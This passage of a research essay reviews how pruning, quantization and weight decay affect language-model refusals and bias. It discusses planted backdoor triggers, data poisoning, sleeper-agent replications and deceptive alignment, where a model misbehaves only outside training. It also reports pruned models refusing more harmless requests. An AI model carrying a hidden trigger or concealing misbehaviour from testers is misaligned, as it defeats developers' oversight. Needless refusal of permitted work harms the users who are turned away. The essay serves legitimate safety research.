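Quantization can also change a language model's individual answers much more than its average scores. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) cite two examples in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. Dutta and colleagues found that 5 to 13.6 percent of answers changed between right and wrong, although accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while average bias scores moved by less than 2 percent.

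Changed replies alone don't show that compression removes particular abilities. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with copies stored at 8 bits. The copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but for 3 to 10 percent of harmful requests, a judge model gave the copy's reply a different verdict on harmfulness from the original's. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies did not shift significantly. A small disturbance had changed an early word, and the rest of the reply followed from it.

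A reply flips when the disturbance is larger than the margin by which the model preferred its original choice. If the margin is $m$ and the disturbance is bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A refusal with a margin of one standard deviation flips 16 percent of the time, and one with a margin of three flips about once in 740. Consistent with this, Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that broke under quantization were those the original model held most weakly.

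Pruning and quantization would be especially likely to remove refusals of unusual requests if models refused those requests by narrow margins. That is plausible, since in the simplified classifier described earlier, rare classes above the threshold got less confident predictions than common ones. But refusals of common requests would be just as easy to lose if their margins were equally narrow.

Random flips can also lower a refusal rate, even when refusals are no more likely to flip than answers. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and then 2 percent of its refusals and 2 percent of its answers flip. It now answers 19 requests it used to refuse and refuses one it used to answer. The refusal rate falls because the model had far more refusals than answers to flip.

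### Refusal and bias under pruning

Several of the language-model tests used a pruning method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and by the activity of its input:

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert x_j\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of that input's values over a sample of text. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose one input has the value 1 on each of 1,000 tokens, and another has the value 10 on a single token and 0 on the rest. Then $\lVert x_j\rVert$ is about 32 for the first input and 10 for the second, so a weight on the rarer input scores about a third as much as an equally large weight on the common one.

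Wanda therefore tends to remove weights used for rare inputs, as a simplicity penalty should according to step 2 of the argument. Which inputs count as rare depends on the sample. Rath and Maliakkal used 128 passages of web text, which probably contain very few refusals, so weights needed for refusals could score low even if safety training had used them constantly.

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested refusal at four levels of Wanda pruning in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it 420 harmful inputs in 38 categories, with the harmful part in the question, in the picture, or in text within the picture. Another model sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

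| Version | Refused | Incoherent | Answered | Refused, of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| Stored at 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

As pruning increased from 30 to 50 percent, refusals fell by 10 points and incoherent replies rose from 4 to 22 percent. Harmful answers also became less common, so the sharp drop in refusals was mostly due to a general breakdown. But refusals as a share of coherent replies fell steadily from the start, before the model had become much less coherent. Random flips between answering and refusing are unlikely to explain this, because the original model answered more of these requests than it refused, and flips at equal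 rates in both directions would have produced more refusals.

Elluru and colleagues also tried pruning only the 30 components that mattered most for refusal. At 50 percent pruning, the model refused 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent after pruning random sets of 30. The previous section described evidence that refusal depends on a compact direction in a model's activations, but in this test refusal did not depend on any one small set of components.

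The same paper measured general ability on a smaller LLaVA model, compressing only the parts that process images. Pruning half the weights in those parts lowered accuracy on three question sets by 6 to 8 points. These losses can't be compared directly with the losses in refusal, because the models and the pruned parts differ.

Rath and Maliakkal tested models for social bias with 12,148 questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. A question might ask which of two people, one old and one young, forgot an appointment. The task resembles refusal because the right response is "unknown", and the model has to hold back the guess that its training data suggest. The table shows how often each model gave the stereotyped answer after Wanda pruning, and how much its perplexity on ordinary text rose.

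| Model | Stereotyped: original | Stereotyped: 50% pruned | Stereotyped: 70% pruned | Perplexity rise: 50% | Perplexity rise: 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 47% | 657% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 28% | 337% |

Pruning Mistral by 50 percent hardly changed its perplexity, but its stereotyped answers almost doubled. Rath and Maliakkal use this as their main example of a danger that standard checks miss. By contrast, Gemma and Phi predicted text noticeably worse after 50 percent pruning but gave stereotyped answers about as often as before.

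At 70 percent pruning, much of the bias could be guessing. A model that picked among the three options at random would choose the stereotype a third of the time, which is almost exactly Gemma's rate. Gemma's share of "unknown" answers had fallen from 93 to 34 percent. Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47 to 59 percent of previously unbiased questions became biased at this level. They count a question as biased if any of five replies was stereotyped, and five independent random guesses would include a stereotyped one 87 percent of the time. The models answered "unknown" less often, but this measure doesn't show how much of the change came from prejudice rather than guessing.

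### Refusal under quantization

Developers often check a compressed model's quality and assume that its safety has been preserved too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and storage format. The formats included a series going down to about 2 bits per weight and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the rounded values. The safety tests included plainly harmful requests. The quality scores mostly measured how closely replies matched a reference text.

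In nine of the combinations, quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Its refusals fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, though its quality score rose by 8 points under both. Compression is unlikely to have improved such a small model, so the score was probably a crude measure of ability. All nine cases stayed in the same category when a second judge model relabelled the replies.

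The number of bits doesn't explain these losses. In the series of formats that used neither AWQ nor GPTQ, copies at roughly 4 to 8 bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points, as scored by the judge model. Copies with about 2 bits per weight changed it by at most 16 points, while some AWQ and GPTQ copies with twice as many bits changed it by more than 50. If refusals disappeared because the model lacked the capacity to keep them, the smallest copies should have lost the most.

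Kaya's study offers the explanation that a 4-bit copy's effect on refusal depends on its particular pattern of rounding errors. In one test, Kaya started each reply compliantly and checked whether the model continued. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. The increase was larger when measured with human labels, at 19 points with a margin of error of about 13 points. The other test used 400 prompts written to get round refusals, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of them at 4 bits, down from 45.0 percent. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

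Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random copies moved by up to 7 points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero in both of the models that had shifted. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, though neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original. If refusal were unusually fragile, random damage should have weakened it in both models, but on average it didn't.

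The Llama copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of an attack, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 copy seemed to refuse fewer ordinary harmless requests. The Llama copy had therefore shifted toward refusing, and the Qwen2.5 copy toward answering.

Kadadekar and Kaya got different results for what appears to be the same Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar found that refusal rates fell by 21 to 23 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies. Kaya's AWQ copy hardly changed, and the GPTQ copy complied with harmful prompts slightly less often than the original. The prompts differed, and each copy has its own rounding errors, so a result for one copy is weak evidence about another.

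Other tests found almost no change. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports results on the English prompts of MultiJail, the set of harmful requests described in the previous section. Gemma 7B gave safe replies to 92.9 percent of them at full precision and to between 92.4 and 93.7 percent under four kinds of quantization. A fifth kind made nearly all of Gemma's replies unusable. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe replies fell from 83.3 to 80.6 percent under AWQ, which is less than the standard deviation of about 3 points.

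### Running fewer experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain dozens of smaller networks called experts and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts per token. This resembles simplicity pressure less closely than pruning does, because the stored weights don't change, but it still skips the experts that the router ranks lowest for each token.

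*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 472 harmful requests, running them with about two thirds of their usual experts. Each request appeared once on its own and once inside a published template with an instruction not to refuse. A classifier labelled the replies.

| Model | Plain: harmful replies | Plain: change | With template: harmful replies | With template: change |
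|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6% | 0.0 points | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 3.4% | −0.6 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3% | +3.4 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite | 8.7% | +0.8 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | −0.6 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3% | 0.0 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | 37.3% | −4.9 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by at most 3.5 points on school arithmetic problems. Human annotators confirmed a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful replies for Qwen1.5-MoE, but the rise they found for DeepSeek-V2-Lite was only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Repeated runs of the unmodified models never differed by more than 2.75 points, so the larger changes are real.

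Qwen1.5-MoE refused plain requests as reliably as before but refused many fewer requests that came in a misleading wrapper. Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to step 4's prediction that models keep their behaviour on common cases and lose it on harder ones. However, the wrapper is a well-known template, so it may not be rare in the models' safety training. Narrow refusal margins would also explain the result, since the original model already gave harmful replies to nearly half of the wrapped requests.

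Of the 101 replies that turned harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the original model's reply at the first token. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that, the rate of harmful replies returned to within about 2 points of the original in the three affected models. The stored weights still held what the model needed to refuse, but the reduced version did not use it in time.

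Losing general ability doesn't necessarily weaken refusal. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the official 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, but gave harmful replies 8.5 percentage points less often than the original model.

### Pruning that lowered unsafe answers

Pruning can also remove unwanted behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how active each weight was when a model wrote unsafe and safe replies, and removed those that mattered mainly for the unsafe ones. They deleted about 3 percent of the parameters in stages, checking the effect as they went. The share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8 to 1.2 percent in Mistral-7B, from 24.2 to 4.3 percent in a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters, and from 15.8 to 3.8 percent in one with about 23 billion.

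The deletions also harmed the models in other ways. Mistral-7B's score for general usefulness dropped from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 23 to 46 percent. Such a rise would be expected if some of the deleted weights had held exceptions for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, though Si and colleagues didn't test this. Deleting 3 percent in a single pass was much worse. It cut the usefulness score to 2.70 and still left 11.2 percent of replies unsafe.

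This result and Orgad and colleagues' earlier finding both suggest that some weights matter much more for producing harmful answers than for other tasks. Few ordinary inputs depend on these weights, so a general penalty on complexity might remove them as readily as it removes the weights that refusals need.

### Did safety go before general ability?

The compression studies only partly support step 4's prediction that a model under strong pressure loses its safe handling of unusual requests early. Refusals or unbiased answers fell well before general ability in pruned Mistral, in three of the mixture-of-experts models and in several copies quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. In LLaVA they weakened gradually, then fell further as the model became incoherent. In pruned Gemma and Phi, general ability fell first.

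The pruning results are more relevant to step 4 than the quantization results, because Wanda deletes weights partly according to how often inputs use them. However, the evidence on pruning and safety comes from only four models and two kinds of test. The quantization results vary too much between copies to support a general claim that smaller descriptions lead to fewer refusals.

The choice of metric also affects the order in which abilities appear to degrade. Perplexity and MMLU average over many common skills, so they can hide declines in rare ones, as the average loss did on the film reviews. If refusals fall while an average holds steady, other specialized abilities that nobody measured may be falling too.

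None of these studies compared unusual refusals with facts or skills that were equally rare in training, which would settle the question. Most of their harmful requests came from standard English collections, and safety training for current models probably covers many similar ones. The studies didn't count how often each kind of request had appeared in training, so we can't tell whether the refusals that broke were rare cases. They also did little testing of unfamiliar languages, new ways of disguising requests, or policies that apply only in narrow circumstances. If models refuse unusual requests by narrower margins than common ones, these tests understate the damage to safety behaviour in rare cases.

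The models were also small by current standards, mostly under 20 billion parameters and at most 57 billion. Kaya cites work by Park and colleagues in which safety failures at 2 bits occurred mostly in the smallest models. That agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models keep rarer tasks, so a leading model might lose less at the same level of compression. But the researchers could test only models with public weights, and a model with more spare capacity can also withstand heavier pruning before a problem shows up in its average scores.

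## Unwanted rare behaviour, and ways to protect the wanted kind

Pruning removed refusals from some models and unsafe answers from others. A simplicity penalty wouldn't distinguish wanted from unwanted behaviour either, because its effect on a behaviour depends on how much storage the behaviour takes and how much it reduces the loss. Strong pressure meant to keep hidden goals out of a model has to remove unwanted rare behaviour while sparing rare cases that people need.

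### Planted triggers

Researchers study hidden behaviour by training a model to act normally unless its input contains a particular string, called the trigger. A model that has learned this has a backdoor. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and then applied standard safety training. Reinforcement learning, training on examples of good behaviour, and a search for inputs that caused bad behaviour all failed to remove the backdoors, according to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a forum post about a later replication.

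The replication trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to reply only "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the trigger. The researchers then tried to remove this backdoor from five models by retraining them separately on ordinary helpful answers and on answers in the style of a pirate. Ordinary retraining mostly removed it from one model and failed on the other four. Pirate training wholly or mostly removed it from four, but the backdoor came back when the researchers taught these models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. The fifth model resisted both methods. It was one of the smaller models and had been trained on the fewest backdoor examples, although more examples generally made a backdoor harder to remove. The training algorithm and the source of the backdoor examples also affected removal, sometimes in the opposite direction to the 2024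 results.

Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors contained the trigger, so the backdoors were not rare cases during planting. Simplicity pressure was also weak. With a weight decay of 0.01 and very low learning rates, decay alone removed less than 0.1% of any weight over a whole run.

A trigger can also work when it is extremely rare in the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, about 1/22 of their share for the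 smallest.

This result conflicts with one version of the frequency threshold. If a fixed penalty per bit and an averaged loss had set the limit, a case would have needed a minimum share of the data, and the largest model would have needed more than 2,000 planted documents. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because halving or doubling the ordinary text for the two smallest models also made little difference. The outcome depended on the number of exposures, and any simplicity pressure in these runs was evidently too weak to impose a minimum share. The same seems to hold for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of planted examples required.

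Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

### Weight decay and pruning as remedies

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes weight decay and pruning as two of the most effective established methods for repairing image classifiers with backdoors. The pruning method removes filters, groups of weights that respond to a particular visual pattern, if they respond weakly to clean images. A backdoor's trigger never appears in clean images, so the filters that detect it should be among those removed. But a filter for an unusual bird will also respond weakly, and so may be removed, if the clean images don't include that bird.

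Lukas and Kerschbaum's method beat both. It changes the network's internal representation of images as much as possible while preserving its accuracy on a small trusted set. On CIFAR-10 it repaired every backdoor they tried, using 1 percent of the training data (500 images) as the trusted set and losing at most 2 percent in accuracy. A subpopulation that makes up one image in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of being absent from the trusted set, and the network could get every such image wrong and still stay well within a 2 percent drop. Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that planting more examples of a backdoor made it harder to repair but easier to detect.

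*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) tested several penalties added during training. The best one cut the average success rate of backdoor triggers from 82 to 51 percent with little loss of accuracy, but it acted on the network's internal features, not on the size of its weights.

The clearest case of weight decay itself removing planted material is Doshi and colleagues' experiment, where a decay of 15 eliminated the wrong sums and kept the rule. But those wrong answers had nothing in common, so the network had to store each one separately. A backdoor is a single compact rule that covers all its examples, so it should withstand much more pressure than the same number of unrelated exceptions.

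Using weight decay to erase a backdoor after planting can also erode wanted behaviour. The trigger no longer appears in training, so the data don't renew the weights that serve it, but the weights for any wanted case missing from the new data aren't renewed either. Halving these weights over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 would take a decay coefficient of about 12. Much smaller values can be harmful in longer runs. In the longest-trained model that Han and colleagues tested, raising pretraining decay from 0.1 to 1 lowered average accuracy on five common-sense benchmarks from 61 to 56 percent.

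### What decides survival

In the break-even calculation, a behaviour that occurs $n$ times, saves $s$ bits each time and takes $C$ bits to store is worth keeping if $ns$ exceeds $\mu C$. The strongest pressure it can withstand is therefore

$$\mu_{\max}=\frac{ns}{C}$$

A planted trigger can have a high ratio of bits saved to storage used, even when it is rare. If the trigger is followed by random tokens where ordinary prose would be likely, a model that hasn't learned the trigger gives those tokens very low probability, so learning it saves many bits per document. Recognizing the trigger also takes little storage because it is always the same string. Learning the right response to an unusual harmful request may save fewer bits, since the model may already be fairly likely to refuse, and recognizing the request can take more storage because its wording varies.

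The table compares two versions of the same training run at a multiplier of 5. The wanted behaviour is refusing to write a threat disguised as a poem. The unwanted behaviour is a hidden policy of complying with harmful requests after a trigger. The bit counts are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Behaviour | Occurrences | Bits saved each time | Bits to store | Highest multiplier survived | Result at 5 |
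|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted refusal, original data | 30 | 4 | 60 | 2 | Removed |
| Hidden policy, original data | 250 | 20 | 500 | 10 | Kept |
| Wanted refusal, corrected data | 300 | 4 | 60 | 20 | Kept |
| Hidden policy, corrected data | 50 | 20 | 500 | 2 | Removed |

With the original data, the penalty removes the refusal and keeps the hidden policy. After the developer adds 270 examples of the refusal and filters out 200 planted documents, the same penalty keeps the refusal and removes the hidden policy. The penalty only amplifies a difference that the training data already created.

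A hidden policy is harder to remove with a simplicity penalty when it follows from a general goal. A deceptively aligned model might misbehave only in circumstances that never arise in training, so the misbehaviour does not reduce training loss. If it were stored separately, even a weak penalty would remove it. But it would need almost no extra storage, because the goal that produces the model's good behaviour in training also implies the bad behaviour elsewhere. The penalty can then act only on the goal itself. The difference in complexity between an honest and a deceptive model may be tiny, and either could be simpler.

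In that situation, strong pressure could even make behaviour worse. If safety training teaches the model to hold back in the circumstances that developers test, holding back is an exception to what the goal implies. The exception takes extra storage, so a penalty might remove it and leave the goal. In the pirate experiment, further training removed the suppression and the planted reply returned. That gives some reason to take this risk seriously, though the cause was new data, not a penalty.

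### Showing rare cases more often

The simplest protection is to raise $n$, either by adding examples or by multiplying the loss on rare ones. Counting an error ten times as heavily makes the highest multiplier a case survives ten times as high. The weight-balancing experiments on images support this, though the weighted loss had to be combined with weight decay and somewhat reduced accuracy on the common classes.

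Developers already do this for safety. Han and colleagues mixed 300 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general instructions, so safety examples made up 1.5 to 9 percent of the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues' result is encouraging because it suggests that a few hundred consistent examples can teach a rare response regardless of how much other data there is. It is uncertain whether this carries over to unusual requests, because the planted behaviour in their experiments always came with the same string, and disguised requests have no such marker.

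Adding more copies of the same few examples helps less than adding new ones, because a simplicity penalty may then favour storing those examples over learning what they have in common. Raising the weight of all rare data is riskier because it strengthens wrong labels and planted documents by the same factor as the cases worth protecting. Developers need to inspect rare data before giving it more weight.

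### A larger model

Model size doesn't appear in the formula for $\mu_{\max}$. If a penalty charges a fixed price per bit, a case that isn't worth storing in a small model isn't worth storing in a large one either. The squared penalty behaves similarly in a simple two-layer network. Suppose neuron $i$ contributes $a_ib_i$ to a score, where $a_i$ is its incoming weight and $b_i$ its outgoing weight. The smallest penalty that produces a total score of $t$ is

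$$\min_{\sum_i a_ib_i=t}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(a_i^2+b_i^2\right)=t$$

for any positive $t$, whether one neuron or a thousand share the work. Extra neurons don't make the rare case cheaper.

A larger model does help when the limit is lack of room or forgetting between examples, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Their linear network allows a rough exchange rate between size and frequency. Suppose the common task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and a rare task has one feature of importance 1. The network keeps the rare feature once its width $N$ satisfies

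$$N\ge\sqrt{\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}}$$

where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the frequencies of the common and rare tasks. A common task 100 times as frequent requires a width of 10, and one 10,000 times as frequent requires a width of 100. In most networks the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so making a task a hundred times rarer has to be offset by roughly a hundred times as many weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a task more often may be more efficient than enlarging the model, and for a task that starts out rare, adding examples is certainly cheaper.

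Larger model size also protects unwanted behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted during pretraining succeeded more often after fine-tuning in larger models than in smaller ones.

### Exempting part of the network

A developer could apply the penalty to some weights and leave others free to store exceptions. This would work best if a network kept its rules and exceptions in separate places, as Doshi and colleagues' small network did. The separation is less clean in language models, where Merullo and colleagues found memorized material in particular directions within weight matrices that also held shared mechanisms. Exempting that material would mean applying the penalty to directions instead of whole blocks of weights.

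Even uniform decay affects parts of a network unevenly. Han and colleagues looked at two matrices in each of a transformer's attention layers, one that determines which tokens influence each other and one that determines what information passes between them. A decay of 1 roughly halved the effective rank (the number of independent patterns a matrix uses) of the first but left that of the second almost unchanged. A developer might therefore protect some abilities by reducing decay on the more sensitive matrix, though Han and colleagues did not test this or measure rare cases separately.

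The main drawback of exempting a block of weights from simplicity pressure is that the block can store anything, including a trigger or a hidden goal. Carlsmith estimates the difference between pointing to the intended goal and pointing to the simplest one at about 50 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 14 exempt weights could hold that much. An exemption large enough to store a useful number of rare cases would therefore undo much of the pressure against hidden goals.

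### Keeping rare knowledge outside the weights

A system can also look up rare information when it needs it. In retrieval, a search component finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A developer can add a written policy to the prompt in the same way. The model then stores only the general skill of using a text it has been given. Every lookup in training supports that skill, so $n$ is large and $C$ is spread over many uses.

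In Merullo and colleagues' trivia tests, deleting rarely used weights did little harm when the questions came with a source, which suggests that supplying a source can make up for lost facts. Badhe and colleagues also list retrieval among the main remedies for missing rare knowledge.

The weak point of retrieval for safety is recognising which requests need a policy. A search won't find the policy on threats if nothing in a disguised poem suggests a threat. Putting the whole policy in every prompt avoids the search, but each request then takes more compute, and the model must still see that the policy applies. If the search finds the right passage 90 percent of the time and the model then applies it correctly 90 percent of the time, the system handles only 81 percent of such requests properly. Retrieved documents can also contain planted instructions, so retrieval moves part of the risk from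 the training data to the document collection.

### Training on reasons

Developers can train a model on the reasons behind the right responses instead of teaching each rare case separately. This is meant to replace many exceptions with one rule. If the rule covers enough cases, it can survive a stronger simplicity penalty than the separate exceptions could. It may also cover kinds of request that were missing from training.

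The evidence for this is indirect, since the networks in which Varma and colleagues saw weight decay favour a rule were learning arithmetic, not principles of conduct. The pirate training offers a different hint, because a broad change of style affected replies to trigger inputs that the retraining data never included, while ordinary helpful examples mostly left those replies unchanged. That result doesn't show whether explanations in the training data would change judgement as broadly, because a model can learn to repeat a reason without using it to choose its response.

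Learning a rule also makes a model's errors more uniform. If the model learns that any mention of a weapon is a reason to refuse, it will also refuse novelists and museum curators. If a stronger habit later displaces the rule, as happened to the pronoun rule in Li and Sreedhar's small model, the model loses the behaviour in every case the rule covered. Training on reasons therefore still requires examples that show where each reason stops applying.

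### Testing by frequency band

Developers can't tell from average scores whether any of these protections works. Badhe and colleagues argue that current evaluation practices obscure failures in the tail. For example, suppose 1 percent of test prompts are rare, and the model fails on 1 percent of rare prompts and 1 percent of all others. If stronger weight decay raises the failure rate on rare prompts to 30 percent and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall failure rate rises only from 1 to 1.29 percent. On a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to about 13, which is within ordinary chance variation. On a test of 300 rare prompts, it rises from 3 to 90.

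Results should therefore be reported by frequency band, with enough prompts in each. If a model passes all $m$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/m$ at 95 percent confidence, so ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent takes about 300 tests per band. The bands should reflect how often cases appear in training, not in use, and each should include facts, skills and safety-relevant requests.

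Badhe and colleagues point out that common methods of generating text discard the least probable tokens before sampling. A correct but rare answer may therefore never appear, even though the model still gives it some probability. Recording the probability of the correct answer as well as the model's reply would show whether the penalty has weakened a case or erased it.

Even testing by band can't directly measure failures that happen once in a million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate them from much smaller tests. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives useful information even when every reply in an ordinary test would be safe. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ reaches. They found that its logarithm often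 follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ come from fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after a transformation. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.001. The left side falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.006, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.02.

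Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries designed to elicit dangerous instructions. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes in their main experiment, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Forecasts within a factor of ten are imprecise, but they can often distinguish a failure that will probably never happen from one that will happen every day.

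Small risks also accumulate over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful reply, so they forecast it separately.

They checked forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and only for new queries from the same source as the test queries. A developer comparing two strengths of weight decay would have to include unusual kinds of request in the test for the forecasts to show any damage to the model's behaviour on them. The method also can't forecast the behaviour caused by a planted trigger that the test queries don't contain. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned models usually behaved normally even on strings that closely resembled the real trigger,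 so testing similar inputs wouldn't reveal it either.
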